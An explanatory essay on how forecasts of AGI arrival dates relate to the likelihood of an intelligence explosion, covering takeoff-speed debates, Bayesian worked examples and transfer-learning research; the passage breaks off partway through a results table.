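# How forecasts of AGI arrival time bear on the likelihood of an intelligence explosion

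## What AGI timelines, takeoff and an intelligence explosion are

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI that can do virtually all cognitive work at least as well as people. Researchers disagree about when it will arrive and what would follow. Some expect that AI able to build better AI would set off runaway progress, called an intelligence explosion, while others expect progress to continue at roughly its usual pace. The two disagreements are related because the date AGI arrives is evidence about what would follow. Learning that AGI arrived in 2028, or that it still hadn't arrived by 2050, should change how likely we think an intelligence explosion is.

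### AGI and timelines

A timeline is a forecast of when AGI, or some other milestone, will arrive. Careful forecasters give a probability distribution, and the single year that other people quote from it is usually the median, the year by which the forecaster thinks arrival as likely as not. The spread around that year can be enormous. In the AI Futures Project's *AI Futures Model* (2025), the work of a forecasting group, Eli Lifland put a 10% chance on AI taking over all of a leading AI company's coding by the middle of 2027, a 50% chance by the middle of 2032, and a 90% chance only by 2085. (Lifland has since brought his dates forward.)

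A forecast date also depends on what the forecaster counts as AGI. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues, 2026), a RAND study, defines AGI as AI that can do *most* economically valuable work at or above human level. AI could reach that level years before it can do virtually all cognitive work. To show how much wording matters, the study cites a large 2023 survey of AI researchers, in which the median forecast was 2047 for machines outperforming people at every task and 2116 for "full automation of labor". Two people who each cite one of these dates may seem to disagree by 69 years about the pace of AI, even though both are quoting the same survey.

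The reason the two medians lie so far apart is less clear. Sarma and colleagues attribute the gap to deployment, since engineers have to build the machines and businesses have to adopt them. But the AI Futures Project gives the wording as all human occupations becoming "fully automatable", which seems to be about what machines could do, whether or not anyone adopts them. Some of the 69-year gap probably comes from how the surveyors framed the questions. Better definitions would not remove all disagreement, because Sarma and colleagues observe that people with similar training, in the same organisation and looking at the same data, often reach very different conclusions.

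### Good's argument and recursive self-improvement

The idea of an intelligence explosion goes back to *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965), in which the statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that can far surpass any person, however clever, in every intellectual activity. Good argued that because designing machines is one of these activities, an ultraintelligent machine could design better machines than people can. He concluded that there would then "unquestionably be an 'intelligence explosion'", which would leave human intelligence far behind.

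Good's premises support a weaker conclusion than the one he draws. They establish that the machine could design something better than any human design, but not how much better the next machine would be, how long it would take to build, or whether the one after that would be easier or harder to improve. Ord (2026) points out in *The Dynamics of Intelligence Explosions* that Good only implies the repetition, in which one AI builds a second, the second builds a third, and each is better than its predecessor at building AI. This process could speed up with each step, but it could also slow down if each improvement were smaller or took more work than the one before, in which case Good's "unquestionably" would be too strong.

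Good also thought it "more probable than not" that someone would build an ultraintelligent machine within the twentieth century, but nobody did. His argument for an explosion does not depend on a date, so the missed prediction does not refute it. But he underestimated how hard it would be to build the first machine, so he may also have underestimated how hard it would be to improve it. This is one example of a broader question about what a late arrival is evidence for.

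The process Good described is now called recursive self-improvement, which means AI building better AI, at any speed and with any amount of human help. Ord uses the term this broadly, to include cases where people still do almost all of the work, where the AI builds an entirely new system instead of modifying itself, or where the gains soon stop. By that definition, recursive self-improvement began some time ago. Ord's early examples include AI that found a more efficient way to multiply matrices, a basic operation in AI training, and AI that helps write the code for its successors.

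An intelligence explosion is a much stronger form of recursive self-improvement, powerful enough to make AI progress many times faster within a few years or less. A company's truthful report that its AI helps to build its AI doesn't show that an explosion has started or ever will. Writers do not always distinguish the two. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Quickly, There's No Time*, grants that recursive self-improvement does not begin at any one moment, but finds it useful to speak of a point where it has begun "in earnest", with people increasingly out of the loop and each advance bringing the next one sooner. That is close to what "explosion" means here.

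Many discussions concern a narrower case, the software intelligence explosion, in which AI progress accelerates through better algorithms alone while the stock of computer chips stays fixed. It gets this attention because a company can adopt a better algorithm far sooner than anyone can build a chip factory, so if a very fast explosion is possible, software is the most likely route to it. The effects on the rest of the world are a separate question. In *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion*, MacAskill and Moorhouse (2025) argue that AI able to accelerate research could bring about a century of technological progress in a few years, including progress in medicine, weapons and materials as well as AI.

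### Gradual and sudden takeoff

Takeoff is the transition from AI that matters economically to AI far beyond human ability. Writers define its start and end differently, so one writer's "three-year takeoff" may cover different stages of AI development from another's. Takeoff is gradual if AI has large effects on the world well before the period of fastest growth, and sudden if it has few such effects before then. The older names, slow and fast takeoff, cause much confusion because "slow takeoff" sounds like a forecast that AGI is far away.

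Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, argued in *Takeoff speeds* (2018) that a gradual takeoff is more likely. He reasoned that a slightly worse version of something is easier to build than the thing itself, so somebody will build slightly worse versions of AGI first, and those would already transform the world. To make the claim checkable, he proposed calling takeoff gradual if world output doubles over a complete four-year interval before the first one-year interval in which it doubles.

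*Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds* explains that world output now doubles about every 25 years, which is growth of about 2.8% a year. Doubling in four years requires about 19% a year, and doubling in one year requires 100%. The four-year interval must be "complete" before the one-year doubling starts, so a world where output stood still for three years and doubled in the fourth would rightly fail the test. Its output would have doubled over four years, but the one-year doubling would fall inside that interval.

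If world output doubles between 2030 and 2034, again by 2036, and once more by 2037, the takeoff is gradual by Christiano's test, because output doubled over four years before it doubled in one. The economy still ends up growing about 35 times as fast as it does today. If output instead grows at its usual 2.8% a year until 2036 and then doubles in a year, the takeoff is sudden. The final speed is the same in both cases, and self-improving AI could cause either, but the gradual takeoff gives several years of unmistakable warning. A gradual takeoff can contain an intelligence explosion because the test compares the order of the doublings and doesn't limit how fast growth eventually becomes.

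World output is an indirect measure of an intelligence explosion. An explosion inside a few companies' data centres might be well under way before other industries found a use for the results, and economic statistics would show little change in the meantime. The same test could be applied directly to AI capability, but capability, unlike output, has no agreed unit, so someone would have to define what it means for it to double.

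Christiano favored the gradual view, but according to *Yudkowsky Contra Christiano On AI Takeoff Speeds*, he gave a sudden takeoff about a one-in-three chance when he debated Eliezer Yudkowsky, the best-known advocate of the sudden view.

### Whether there is an explosion at all

That debate was mostly about the shape of the takeoff. Whether an explosion happens and when AGI arrives are separate questions. AGI could arrive in 2028 and then improve at about the same pace as in the years before, because each gain took more effort than the last and the extra AI labour only offset the added effort, or it could arrive in 2060 and surpass every human expert within months. AGI could also raise economic growth to 10% a year and hold it there. Christiano's test would not classify that case as either kind of takeoff, because the test applies only if a one-year doubling eventually happens.

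Opinion remains divided on whether to expect an intelligence explosion. In September 2026 the futurist Ramez Naam published a sceptic's view of recursive self-improvement, *Where's the "intelligence explosion"?* (Naam, 2026). The next day, *"Window for action may close" if AI begins improving itself* (Olson, 2026) reported a warning from AI pioneers and executives that the world is not ready for a rapid intelligence explosion. The AI Futures Project, whose forecasters take the possibility very seriously, used its forecasting model to run many simulations of what happens once AI has taken over all AI research. In some, AI far surpassed human ability within months. In others, the explosion did not last, and further progress had to wait for more computing power.

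### The milestones between here and superintelligence

Because "AGI" can mean so many things, the AI Futures Project has largely stopped using the term and instead forecasts a series of narrower milestones. Two of them involve research taste, which is skill at choosing research directions and experiments and at learning from the results. Research taste is distinct from coding skill, which lets a laboratory run its experiments sooner.

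| Milestone | What the AI can do | How the AI Futures Project makes it precise |
|---|---|---|
| Automated Coder | All of an AI company's coding | Working alone on 5% of the company's computing power, it is as productive as the human coders would be without AI |
| Superhuman AI Researcher | All AI research | It is also an Automated Coder, and on 1% of the computing power it matches the research taste of a staff as skilled as the company's best researcher |
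| Superintelligent AI Researcher | AI research far beyond any person's | Its lead over the best researcher is twice the best researcher's lead over the median one |
| Top-Expert-Dominating AI (TED-AI) | Virtually every cognitive task, at least as well as top experts | With a large technology company's resources and three months to prepare, it could automate 95% of remote jobs in the United States |
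| Artificial superintelligence | Virtually every cognitive task, far better than anyone | Its lead over the best humans is twice their lead over the median professional |

The group has since put two of these definitions more bluntly. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) write in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that an Automated Coder exists when the leading AI company would rather fire its human software engineers than stop using AI for coding. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) write in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a Superhuman AI Researcher exists when a company would rather keep the AI and dismiss all its human researchers than have the world's best human researchers and no AI.

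TED-AI is the closest match to AGI as defined above, and the forecasters label it "AGI" in some of their charts. The Superhuman AI Researcher is the most important milestone for an explosion, because from that point AI can improve AI without human researchers, and it may well come before TED-AI. Patel (2026), in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development*, expects AI to equal the best human AI researchers within a couple of years at most, and the resulting burst of progress to produce AI that equals the best experts in every field by 2030. On that view the explosion leads to AGI, whereas in Good's account a machine better than people at everything comes first.

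To place these milestones on one scale, the group uses effective compute, which is the amount of computation used to train an AI multiplied by the efficiency of the algorithms that use it. If a company doubles the computation in its training runs and also finds algorithms that need half as much computation for the same result, its effective compute rises fourfold. A software intelligence explosion would be very fast growth in effective compute that came entirely from better algorithms. The measure's weakness is that every figure depends on a choice of capability test, as Lifland and colleagues acknowledge. Engineers can only say that an algorithm needs half the computation for the same result if they have some way to tell that two AI systems are equally capable.

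### What a date might change

The arrival date of AGI might alter beliefs about three questions. The first is how far transfer learning goes, meaning how far the ability an AI gains by training on some tasks carries over to tasks it never trained on. The second is whether today's AI systems are early forms of general intelligence, so that AGI will be a more developed version of them, or whether AGI will need something they lack. The third is whether AI that improves AI would set off an intelligence explosion.

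## How an arrival date can be evidence about an explosion

### Forecasts and arrivals

If AGI arrives in 2028, the date will be evidence about how hard AGI was to build. A forecaster's decision to move her median from 2040 to 2028 is a fact about her rather than about the world. It may also be informative, but only because something presumably changed her mind, and someone who already knows what changed it learns little from the new date.

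Eliezer Yudkowsky explains why in *Argument Screens Off Authority*, using a sprinkler that runs for 10% of the night. While it runs, the pavement has a 90% chance of being slippery, so someone who knows only that it is night should put the chance at 9%. Someone who knows the sprinkler is on should say 90%, and learning that it is night doesn't change that, because night affects the pavement only through the sprinkler. Similarly, an expert's belief is a clue to evidence that other people haven't seen, and it adds little once they have seen that evidence themselves.

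An expert's opinion usually adds something to the stated arguments, though. Yudkowsky allows that a good expert is more likely to know of counterevidence, and that judging a step in an argument may take decades of experience. A reader of his essay objects that the arguments people present are often a small fraction of what convinced them. These points apply to AGI forecasts, which depend heavily on judgement. But if ten forecasters have studied the same graph of AI progress, their forecasts are not ten separate pieces of evidence, and a person who updates on the graph and then on the forecasts has counted the graph twice.

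An arrival is different because nobody can observe it in advance. Someone who had read everything written about AGI by 2026 would still be unsure how hard it is to build, and an arrival in 2028 would resolve much of that uncertainty. A year that passes without AGI is also evidence, though weak evidence if few people expected AGI that year.

Some forecasts already assume that AI will speed up AI research, so using their dates as evidence of such a speed-up would also be partly circular. For example, in a model published by Open Philanthropy, a grant-making foundation, allowing for this speed-up and for heavier spending moved the median date from 2053 to 2043.

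A forecast also needs to define AGI. Ajeya Cotra observes on the blog Planned Obsolescence that people with the very shortest timelines are disproportionately forecasting a milder version of "AGI". If a company announces AGI in 2028 and means AI that handles most office work passably, the date is evidence about how hard that level was to reach, but weaker evidence about anything beyond it.

### Three links between a date and an explosion

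If early arrival and an explosion tend to go together, one possible reason is that the explosion, or the feedback that later becomes one, makes AGI arrive early. AI that is good at improving AI would start speeding up research before AGI exists, so AGI would arrive sooner.

The arrival date might also affect the likelihood of an explosion. The stock of chips, the number of researchers and the laws will differ between 2028 and 2060, and any of these differences could help or hinder AI that improves itself.

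Or a third factor might drive both. The main candidate is AGI difficulty, meaning how much more capability AGI requires than today's AI has. If AGI is easy, it comes early, and the gap between useful AI and AI that can do everything must also be small, since it cannot be larger than the whole gap between today's AI and AGI. Tom Davidson, who built the Open Philanthropy model, makes this point in *What a compute-centric framework says about AI takeoff speeds* (2023). He measures takeoff as the time from AI that could readily automate 20% of cognitive tasks, weighted by economic value, to AI that could readily automate all of them. When he lowers his median estimate of the computation needed to train AGI by a factor of 100,000, his probability that takeoff lasts less than a year rises from about 25% to about 40%.

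Which of these links is at work matters little for prediction, since any of them makes the date informative, but it matters a great deal to someone who wants to change the outcome. Seeing the sprinkler running is some reason to think it is night, but turning it on at noon won't make it dark. Similarly, if an early date and an explosion are both likely because AGI is easy to build, a treaty that delays AGI by ten years changes the date but not how hard AGI is to build.

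An arrival date is evidence about how hard AGI was to build only to the extent that difficulty determined the date, so the treaty would also weaken that evidence. If AGI arrived in 2045 after a ten-year ban, we would learn less about its difficulty than if it arrived in 2045 after twenty years of all-out effort. A delay caused by a war or a chip shortage would weaken the evidence in the same way.

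### The argument that gradual takeoff brings AGI sooner

Most of the careful work on these links concerns gradual and sudden takeoff, and it begins with a causal argument. *Gradual take-off implies shorter timelines* lays out this argument premise by premise and credits it to Christiano and to Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher.

1. AGI difficulty is fixed. The comparison covers only worlds where the same amount of progress separates today's AI from AGI.
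2. In a gradual takeoff, AI becomes very useful well before AGI. In a sudden one, it is not very valuable until it reaches some threshold, at which point something like self-improvement begins.
3. Useful AI speeds up AI research. It does some of the research itself, it attracts money, talent and chips, and by taking over other jobs it frees people to work on AI.
4. Faster research covers the same distance in less time.

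So AGI comes sooner in the gradual world. A graph of research speed against time, which the post owes to Rob Kirk, shows why. The area under the curve up to the arrival of AGI is the total progress made. That area has to be about the same in both worlds, so the world with slower research takes longer to reach AGI.

Suppose, for illustration, that AGI is 20 units of progress away. In the sudden world, research moves at one unit a year, so AGI takes 20 years. In the gradual world, research moves at one unit a year for five years, two units a year for the next five, and four units a year after that. It covers 15 units in the first ten years and reaches AGI after a little over 11.

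Davidson estimates that by the time AI can automate 20% of cognitive tasks, it will speed up AI research progress by a factor of about 1.3 on conservative assumptions and about 1.8 on more aggressive ones. He also estimates that, for a given AGI difficulty, shortening takeoff by two years delays AGI by three. AI would therefore reach the 20% milestone five years later, and its early help with research would be delayed by the same amount.

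The third premise can fail. One commenter on the post notes that if companies in the sudden world already spend as much on AI as they can usefully spend, extra investment in the gradual world would add nothing. Another points out that businesses take time to work out how to use AI, and that a laboratory whose models improve very quickly may not bother to sell the current one. Both objections weaken the part of the premise about money, but AI could still do research directly, unless that research is limited by something AI labour can't supply, such as chips.

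A more serious problem is that holding the difficulty of AGI fixed may not settle which world reaches it first. Another commenter constructs two cases with the same AGI difficulty and gets opposite answers. The first case assumes that, without help from early AI, AGI would arrive in 20 years in both worlds. Early AI does help in the gradual world, so AGI arrives sooner there, perhaps after ten years. The second case assumes instead that AI *halfway* to AGI would arrive in 20 years in both worlds. The sudden world then leaps to AGI almost at once, while the gradual world would need ten more years without help from early AI. That help brings the gradual world's AGI forward from year 30 to year 25, which is still five years behind the sudden world.

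The second case gives the opposite result because the sudden world makes its leap before AGI, not on reaching it. In Kirk's picture, the sudden world's curve spikes near the end and encloses a lot of area in very little time. The argument therefore needs a further premise, that research in the gradual world is at least as fast at every moment until AGI. The conclusion follows from that premise, but as another reader complained, the argument is then close to the truism that faster progress reaches AGI sooner. It still has some value, because premises 2 and 3 give a reason to expect faster research in the gradual world for most of the period.

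There is also some doubt about what, besides difficulty, should stay the same between the two worlds. It could be total research effort, human research effort, or the rules people use to allocate resources. If total effort stays the same and includes AI's own work, there cannot be any of the extra help described in premise 3.

Stefan Schubert offered an apparent counterexample. If takeoff is sudden, AGI could conceivably arrive tomorrow, but a gradual takeoff has to take years, so here the sudden takeoff brings the earlier date. The reply he received was that the two scenarios differ in difficulty, because AGI can arrive tomorrow only if hardly any more progress is needed. This reply rescues the argument, but it also shows how heavily the argument depends on holding difficulty fixed, when nobody knows what the difficulty is.

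### When nobody knows how hard AGI is

Yudkowsky raised this complaint in a written debate with Christiano (Yudkowsky and Christiano, 2021). Christiano had written that a gradual takeoff seems to mean AI has a larger impact on the world, sooner. Yudkowsky replied that the date when superintelligence comes within reach depends on what one believes about how intelligence scales. People who expect a sudden takeoff may well put that date earlier, so drawing both curves to reach superintelligence on the same date already assumes an answer to the disputed question.

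Shlegeris once accepted the fixed-difficulty argument. He still thinks slow takeoffs cause shorter timelines, but he argues that they are also evidence for longer ones. If takeoff is going to be gradual, AI should pass various landmarks well before AGI, such as earning a trillion dollars a year or being as competent as a bee. As long as it has not passed them, AGI is probably some way off. If takeoff is going to be sudden, the missing landmarks are much weaker evidence of that, since AI might pass several of them almost at once. So if two people look at the same AI systems, the one who expects a sudden takeoff will think less progress remains before AGI.

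Shlegeris concluded that, on balance, arguments for a sudden takeoff should shorten a person's timelines. He thinks this is why the people he knows who expect slow takeoffs also tend to expect long timelines. *“Slow” takeoff is a terrible term for “maybe even faster takeoff, actually”* notes the same pairing in Christiano's views, but leans weakly toward a smooth takeoff reaching AGI sooner on average. Cotra agrees with Shlegeris in a footnote, saying that slower takeoff probably goes with a longer wait for AI that can fully automate science.

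These arguments infer the arrival date from the kind of takeoff, but probability theory also allows the reverse inference. If AGI is more likely to arrive early with a sudden takeoff than with a gradual one, then early arrival is evidence for a sudden takeoff. Someone who agrees with Shlegeris should therefore consider a sudden takeoff more likely if AGI arrives in 2028, and less likely with each year that passes without AGI.

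Christiano reasoned similarly about an extreme case. Yudkowsky asked him whether his prediction would change if "all hell breaks loose" in 2025 instead of 2055. Christiano answered that his prediction would have been wrong if this meant a Dyson sphere, a structure built around a star to collect its energy, but not if things merely felt crazy. The rest of their exchange showed that he expected powerful AI to come from an industry that had already put trillions of dollars into research. In 2021 he estimated that spending on AI research was closer to $10 billion a year. Superintelligence by 2025 would therefore have come before most of the investment that he expected to make its arrival gradual.

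### A model with a movable threshold

One reply to Shlegeris came from the author of *Modelling Continuous Progress*, which puts the disagreement into a differential equation adapted from the philosopher Nick Bostrom. Let I stand for the intelligence of AI, and suppose that it grows according to

dI/dt = (c + f(I) × I) × I

Here c is the steady effort that the outside world puts into improving AI, and f(I) is the fraction of the AI's own intelligence that can usefully go into improving itself. While f is zero, growth is exponential. Once f reaches one, growth is much faster than exponential, and on paper it becomes infinite within a finite time. (Ord thinks this last feature somewhat less likely in reality, because each round of improvement takes some physical time and that time can only shrink so far.)

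In between, f rises along an S-shaped curve centred on a threshold, the level of intelligence that counts as AGI. A parameter d sets how steep the curve is. If d is infinite, f jumps from zero to one at the threshold, which is a sudden takeoff. If d is small, f rises over a wide range of intelligence levels, so AI contributes a little to its own improvement well before it reaches AGI.

With the threshold fixed at 4, AGI arrived at time 1.5 (in arbitrary units) when d was 0.5, and after time 2 when the change was a jump. This illustrates the fixed-difficulty argument that AGI arrives earlier when the change is gradual, because AI starts helping sooner.

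But the threshold is meaningful only relative to where AI starts, and nobody knows how far above today's AI it lies. The model's author had been comparing possible worlds, whereas Shlegeris was comparing what a person should believe without knowing which one is real. To represent that uncertainty, the author suggested assigning a lower threshold to worlds with a more sudden takeoff.

In the same equation, with c and the starting intelligence both set to 1 and the threshold at 4 in both worlds, the gradual world (d = 0.5) reaches AGI at about time 0.87 and the sudden world at about 1.39. If the threshold is halved in the sudden world only, that world reaches AGI at about 0.69, ahead of the gradual world, although nothing about how AI improves itself has changed. The author agreed that Shlegeris was probably right overall, but knew of no rigorous way to weigh the lower threshold against the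 earlier acceleration. The equation can't settle which effect is larger, because the thresholds have to be chosen first.

### A worked example

An invented example shows how both claims can be true at once. Suppose AGI is equally likely to be easy or hard to build. Takeoff is sudden with probability 0.7 if AGI is easy and 0.2 if it is hard. The third column of the table gives the chance that AGI arrives by 2030 for each combination of difficulty and takeoff. Whether AGI is easy or hard, that chance is higher if takeoff is gradual, as the fixed-difficulty argument requires.

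| Case | Probability of the case | Chance of AGI by 2030 | Case occurs and AGI arrives by 2030 | Case occurs and AGI does not arrive by 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Easy, gradual | 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.15 | 0.9 | 0.135 | 0.015 |
| Easy, sudden | 0.5 × 0.7 = 0.35 | 0.7 | 0.245 | 0.105 |
| Hard, gradual | 0.5 × 0.8 = 0.40 | 0.2 | 0.080 | 0.320 |
| Hard, sudden | 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.10 | 0.1 | 0.010 | 0.090 |
| Total | 1.00 | | 0.470 | 0.530 |

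Before anyone knows the date, the probability of a sudden takeoff is 0.35 + 0.10 = 0.45. If AGI arrives by 2030, the two sudden cases make up 0.255 (0.245 + 0.010) of the total probability of 0.470, so the probability of a sudden takeoff rises to about 0.54. If AGI has not arrived by 2030, they make up 0.195 (0.105 + 0.090) of the total of 0.530, so it falls to about 0.37.

Early arrival makes a sudden takeoff more likely here because it is strong evidence that AGI was easy. It raises the probability of easy AGI from 0.50 to 0.81, and easy AGI usually means a sudden takeoff. If the difficulty were already known, early arrival would make a sudden takeoff less likely, lowering its probability from 0.70 to about 0.64 if AGI was easy and from 0.20 to 0.11 if it was hard. This reversal is known as Simpson's paradox. Shlegeris does not contradict the fixed-difficulty argument, because the argument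 applies when the difficulty is known and he treats it as unknown.

The two possible results, weighted by their chances, average to the starting probability. There is a 0.47 chance of ending at 0.54 and a 0.53 chance of ending at 0.37, and before rounding these combine to 0.255 + 0.195 = 0.45. This holds for any inputs, because if a person expected the date to raise or lower her probability on average, she should have changed it already. For the same reason, early and late arrival cannot both raise her probability once she has weighed all the arguments, even if there are good arguments that each makes an explosion more likely.

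Other inputs reverse the result. If the arrival chances in the table stay the same but takeoff is sudden with probability 0.45 whether AGI is easy or hard, early arrival lowers the probability of a sudden takeoff to about 0.37, because the only remaining connection is that gradual takeoffs reach AGI sooner. With the overall probability still at 0.45, early arrival makes no difference when takeoff is sudden with probability of about 0.57 for easy AGI and 0.33 for hard AGI. That gap is about 23 percentage points, compared with 50 in the original example. Davidson's estimates shifted by 15 points for a takeoff of under a year, which would be too small a gap for early arrival to raise the probability here. The comparison is loose, since he measures how long takeoff lasts and the arrival chances in the table are made up, but it suggests that early arrival could be evidence either for or against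 a sudden takeoff.

A sudden takeoff is also not the same as an explosion. *A “slow takeoff” might still look fast* notes that gradual AI progress can fail Christiano's test for a gradual takeoff, which requires world output to double over four years before it doubles in one. Suppose AI does the same kinds of work as people and its output grows fivefold every year. In the year when its output goes from one third of human output to five thirds, the total doubles. Over the four years before that, the total had risen by only about a third, plus ordinary economic growth. The takeoff is therefore sudden even though AI's growth rate never changed.

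The differential equation in *Modelling Continuous Progress* also separates the two ideas. A separate parameter sets how powerful self-improvement is once it begins, and when it is low, growth after the threshold is much slower even if self-improvement starts abruptly. In Planned Obsolescence, Cotra describes the opposite combination, a "slow" takeoff that still contains a loop in which AI improves AI faster and faster. The loop has to wait for AI to automate the physical side of making chips and machines, but it still transforms the world within years.

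Applying the example to explosions would mean replacing 0.7 and 0.2 with the probabilities of an explosion if AGI is easy and if it is hard, then asking how the prospect of an explosion changes the chance of AGI by 2030. The arrival date might turn out to make no difference. Someone who thinks that an explosion is equally likely with easy or hard AGI, that its feedback would begin only after AGI arrives, and that the state of the world at the time does not affect its likelihood should give an explosion the same probability whether AGI arrives in 2028 or 2060.

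## What early or late arrival would say about transfer learning

How hard AGI is to build depends partly on how much training an AI on one task improves its performance on others. If learning to prove theorems also makes an AI better at auditing accounts and planning experiments, its developers can train it on a small part of human work and it will pick up much of the rest. They have far more to do if every skill needs its own training, and AGI should then take longer.

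### Transfer, coverage and learning on the job

Suppose a company trains an AI only on mathematics problems, and the AI then writes better computer programs. This is an example of transfer, because something the AI learned from mathematics, perhaps the habit of checking each step before taking the next, also helped it program.

An AI that has trained on ten thousand programs for sorting lists may write another one without transferring anything it learned, because the new task is almost the same as the old ones. Bouchard (2025) argues in *Frozen skills aren't general intelligence* that an AI that can do more things because its developers trained it on more things has not generalised. An outsider who doesn't know the training data can't tell whether a new ability comes from this wider coverage or from transfer.

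Learning on the job is also different from transfer. A new bookkeeper who masters her office's unusual software in a week is learning from new experience, whereas transfer concerns how well she does on her first morning. Today's AI systems mostly can't keep what they learn at work, so their performance in a new job depends largely on transfer.

Researchers can measure transfer by training an AI on some tasks and testing it on others, or by working out how much training data the earlier training saved. Hernandez, Kaplan and colleagues (2021), in *Scaling Laws for Transfer*, measured the saving. They trained language models on ordinary text and then on programs written in Python, and compared them with models of the same size that had seen only Python. In one case, a model that had read text first needed just 300,000 characters of Python to do as well as its counterpart did with about a thousand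 times as many. When Python was scarce, the saving followed a simple formula:

D_T = k × D_F^0.18 × N^0.38

D_T is the amount of extra Python that would have helped the model as much as the text did, D_F is the amount of Python the model trained on, N is the size of the model, and k is a constant. The exponent on N is about twice the exponent on D_F, so making a model 10 times larger increased transfer about as much as giving it 100 times more Python. This was an early reason to expect transfer to improve as companies built larger models. But the experiment covered only transfer into Python, and small models with plenty of Python did worse if they had trained on text first.

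Barnett (2024), in *An Empirical Study of Scaling Laws for Transfer*, looked for the limit of what pre-training can save. (Pre-training is the long first stage, in which a model learns to predict a huge body of text.) He fitted the formula

L = (A × p^−α + G) × f^−β + E

where L is the model's error on a task, p is the amount of pre-training, f is the amount of training data from the task itself, and E is error that no training can remove. With unlimited pre-training, the term A × p^−α disappears but G remains. Barnett calls G the transfer gap. If it is zero, enough pre-training can make up for having very little task data. If it is large, only more data from the task will help.

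Barnett tested a mid-sized model on five kinds of material. The gap was 0.17 for recent mathematics papers and 2.57 for biographies of people in an invented world. For the biographies, β was 0.123, so halving the removable error would take about 280 times as much task data. Barnett thinks it is too early to draw firm conclusions from this about how hard particular jobs are to automate. Still, the formula shows why weak transfer would delay AGI, since each kind of work would need its own data before it could be automated.

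### Why early arrival suggests broad transfer

The argument for taking early AGI as evidence of broad transfer is that people do many kinds of cognitive work, and much of it produces little data for an AI to learn from. Bouchard's examples include psychotherapy, which therapists rarely record because of privacy, and business negotiations behind closed doors. Nobody seems likely to gather training data for all such work by 2028. If an AI could do virtually all cognitive work that year, much of its ability must have come from training on other things.

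Bouchard starts from similar premises and argues in the opposite direction. AlphaStar, which reached the top league of the strategy game StarCraft II, practised for the equivalent of 60,000 years. Bouchard calculates that a professional player has had at most 23 years of practice, so the AI needed over 2,500 times as much. Since AI learns this slowly, generalises poorly and lacks data for most skills, Bouchard puts the chance of AGI before the end of 2032 at well under 1 in 1,000. If AGI did arrive by then, either transfer would have to be much better than Bouchard thinks, or developers would have to be able to train AI on far more of human work than seems possible.

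AlphaStar is a poor example of weak transfer, because it had little earlier training to transfer from. Bouchard's more relevant evidence was that no language model had ever produced a correct and novel idea in any academic field, but that is no longer true. Patel describes AI solving a Millennium Prize problem, one of the most famous open problems in mathematics, in 88 hours. But companies train AI very heavily on mathematics, so this success is weak evidence of what AI can do in fields where they train it less.

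### The task-by-task route

The argument from early arrival assumes that developers can't train AI on most human tasks, but they might get surprisingly close. Much recent training takes place in environments, which are simulated workplaces with tools, tasks and automatic scoring. The AI practises there by reinforcement learning, which strengthens whatever led to success. Software can now generate these environments in bulk. *Scaling Laws for Tool-Use Agents via Controllable Environment Synthesis* (Szot, Abnar and colleagues, 2026) used 458,752 tasks generated this way to train 849 models.

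Suppose human work consists of 100,000 kinds of task. If each environment teaches only its own task, developers need 100,000 environments. If each also helps with the 50 most similar tasks, about 2,000 might be enough. So this route needs some transfer, but only between very similar tasks. An AI built this way could count as AGI in 2030 and still be unable to do a kind of work nobody thought to include.

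Experiments with generated environments do find transfer between similar tasks. *Agent-World* (2026) increased the number of training environments from none to 1,978 and tested the resulting models on four kinds of tool use, such as searching the web and handling airline bookings. The average score rose from 18.4% to 38.5%, with smaller gains per environment after the first 500. Gains also shrank in *EnvFactory* (2026), where going from 50 to 75 environments helped more than going from 75 to 85, possibly because the later environments overlapped with the earlier ones. Szot and colleagues found that as training data grows, adding more varied tools and databases helps more than adding more tasks.

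This would be mildly encouraging for a developer following the task-by-task route, since software can generate variety. But all these tests involved using software tools, so they provide little evidence about whether the same training helps with legal judgement or therapy. A patient is also much harder to simulate than an airline's booking system, and scoring the result is harder still.

The more practical this route is, the less we can learn about transfer from an early date. Suppose someone thinks broad and weak transfer are equally likely, and gives AGI by 2030 a 50% chance if transfer is broad and a 20% chance if it is weak. If AGI arrives by 2030, her probability of broad transfer should rise from 50% to 71%. If she also learns that companies can generate good environments for most occupations, she might raise the 20% to 40%, and AGI by 2030 would then raise her probability of broad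 transfer only to 56%.

Other observations could distinguish the two routes better than the arrival date. The best evidence would come from leaving everything about one profession out of training and then testing the AI on that profession, which only a developer could do. Outsiders could test an AI on work that did not exist when its training ended, such as applying a newly passed tax law. They could also watch the order in which abilities appear. If transfer is weak, AI should become competent in one occupation after another as companies build training environments for each, whereas broad transfer should let it improve almost as fast in occupations without them.

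Scores on unfamiliar puzzles are hard to interpret without knowing what the model trained on. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* announcement reports a score of 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games whose rules the player must work out by playing. This would be impressive evidence of broad transfer if the model had never practised on such games. But a company can generate thousands of similar games for training, and a model trained on them would be showing transfer only between similar games.

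### From mathematics and code to other work

Controlled experiments avoid this problem because the researchers know what they trained the model on. Most of these experiments begin with mathematics or code, where a computer can check the answers.

Huan, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Does Math Reasoning Improve General LLM Capabilities?*, trained copies of one 14-billion-parameter model on the same mathematics questions in different ways. A copy trained by reinforcement learning improved from 29.7% to 40.6% on a programming test and from 42.6% to 57.7% on hard science questions, and stayed at about 70% on following instructions. A copy trained to imitate a stronger model's worked solutions did almost as well on the science questions, but fell to 21.9% in programming and from 69.2% to 42.3% in following instructions. So transfer depends on the training method as well as the training material.

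Huan and colleagues also propose a Transferability Index, which divides a model's average relative gain on other tasks by its average relative gain in mathematics. The index can mislead, so the separate test scores are a safer guide. One of the imitating models scored 741% on reasoning outside mathematics, the highest of the three, even though it got worse at two of the four tests. Its score on a planning test had risen from 10.7 to 69.3, which outweighed the losses, and the index divided the resulting average by a small gain in mathematics.

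*Where and What to Reward?* (Yin, Fu and colleagues, 2026) compared reinforcement learning on mathematics with reinforcement learning on ordinary conversation, using a 4-billion-parameter model and 5,000 prompts for each. A program checked the mathematics answers, and another AI, trained on human preferences, rated the conversations.

| Training | Mathematics (MATH500) | Programming (HumanEval) | Conversation (AlpacaEval 2) |
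|---|---|---|---|
| None beyond the base model | 71.6 | 58.5 | 4.3 |
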